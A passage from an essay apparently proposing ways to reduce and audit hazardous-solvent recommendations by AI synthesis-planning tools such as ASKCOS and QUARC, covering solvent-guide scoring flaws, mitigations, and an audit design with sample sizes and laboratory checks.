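The most serious objection is that the tool would optimise a guide's score instead of reducing actual harm. For example, chloroform's class in CHEM21 had to be corrected by hand. If a developer used the formula without the corrections, chloroform would have h = 1 and dichloromethane h = 2, and the tool would start to recommend chloroform in place of dichloromethane. The choice of guide matters too. CHEM21 ranks 2-methyltetrahydrofuran above dichloromethane, but the GSK-based scores in Datta and colleagues' study put it slightly lower, at 4.71 against 4.78. In the chatbot experiment, one synthesis used so much methanol, which CHEM21 recommends, that its risk was equivalent to 19 g of chloroform per gram of product.

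A developer can reduce this problem by using the corrected classes, giving highly hazardous solvents an h of 3, and checking the results against a second guide. The University of York's interactive guide estimates the risk in the user's own process, so a tool could use its risk ratio in place of h if the chemist enters the working conditions. Even a crude penalty would be better than none for clear cases such as benzene. A careful developer might penalise only solvents that several guides rank as hazardous.

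### An audit that would test a tool

An audit could measure both whether a tool favours hazardous solvents and whether an intervention helps. ASKCOS is open source and QUARC's trained models are public, so an independent group could start with those two. It would work as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of reactions from patents that the tool has not trained on, with no more than one reaction from each patent and enough of each common type.
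2. Record the tool's first suggestion and its first three for every reaction, with the intervention switched off and then on.
3. Classify the suggested solvents, the solvents in the patents and those in the training data with the same guide, and repeat this with a second guide.
4. Compare the hazardous shares for each type of reaction.
5. Run a random sample of the changed suggestions in the laboratory.

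The auditors should publish the reactions and the rules for counting mixtures before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose the reactions or rules that give the most favourable result. They should test later versions of the tool on the same reactions, as long as developers keep these out of the training data. A general language model's answers vary, so auditors should run it several times per reaction. They should also use two prompts, one that asks only for conditions and one that also asks for a recommended solvent.

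With 1,000 reactions, a hazardous share of 60% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. For a type with only 50 reactions, the margin would be about 14 points, so the auditors would need a few hundred of each type they want to discuss separately. Suppose the hazardous share in the training data was 60%. If the share in the tool's first suggestions for the same mix of reactions was 75%, the tool would be amplifying the habit, while 60% would mean it was repeating it and 40% would count against York's prediction for that tool.

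The laboratory checks should use reactions for which the intervention replaced a hazardous solvent with a safer one, and not only those that chemists expect to work. Chemists would run each reaction in both solvents and measure the yield, the purity and all the solvent used, including for purification. Sixty pairs would take 120 experiments, far fewer than the 548 that Jia and colleagues ran to test the popularity of amines. If the safer solvent came within ten percentage points of the original yield in 45 of the 60 pairs, the success rate would be 75%, give or take 11 points. The auditors should also try a recommended solvent in some reactions for which the tool still suggested a hazardous one, to find out how often the hazardous one was unnecessary.
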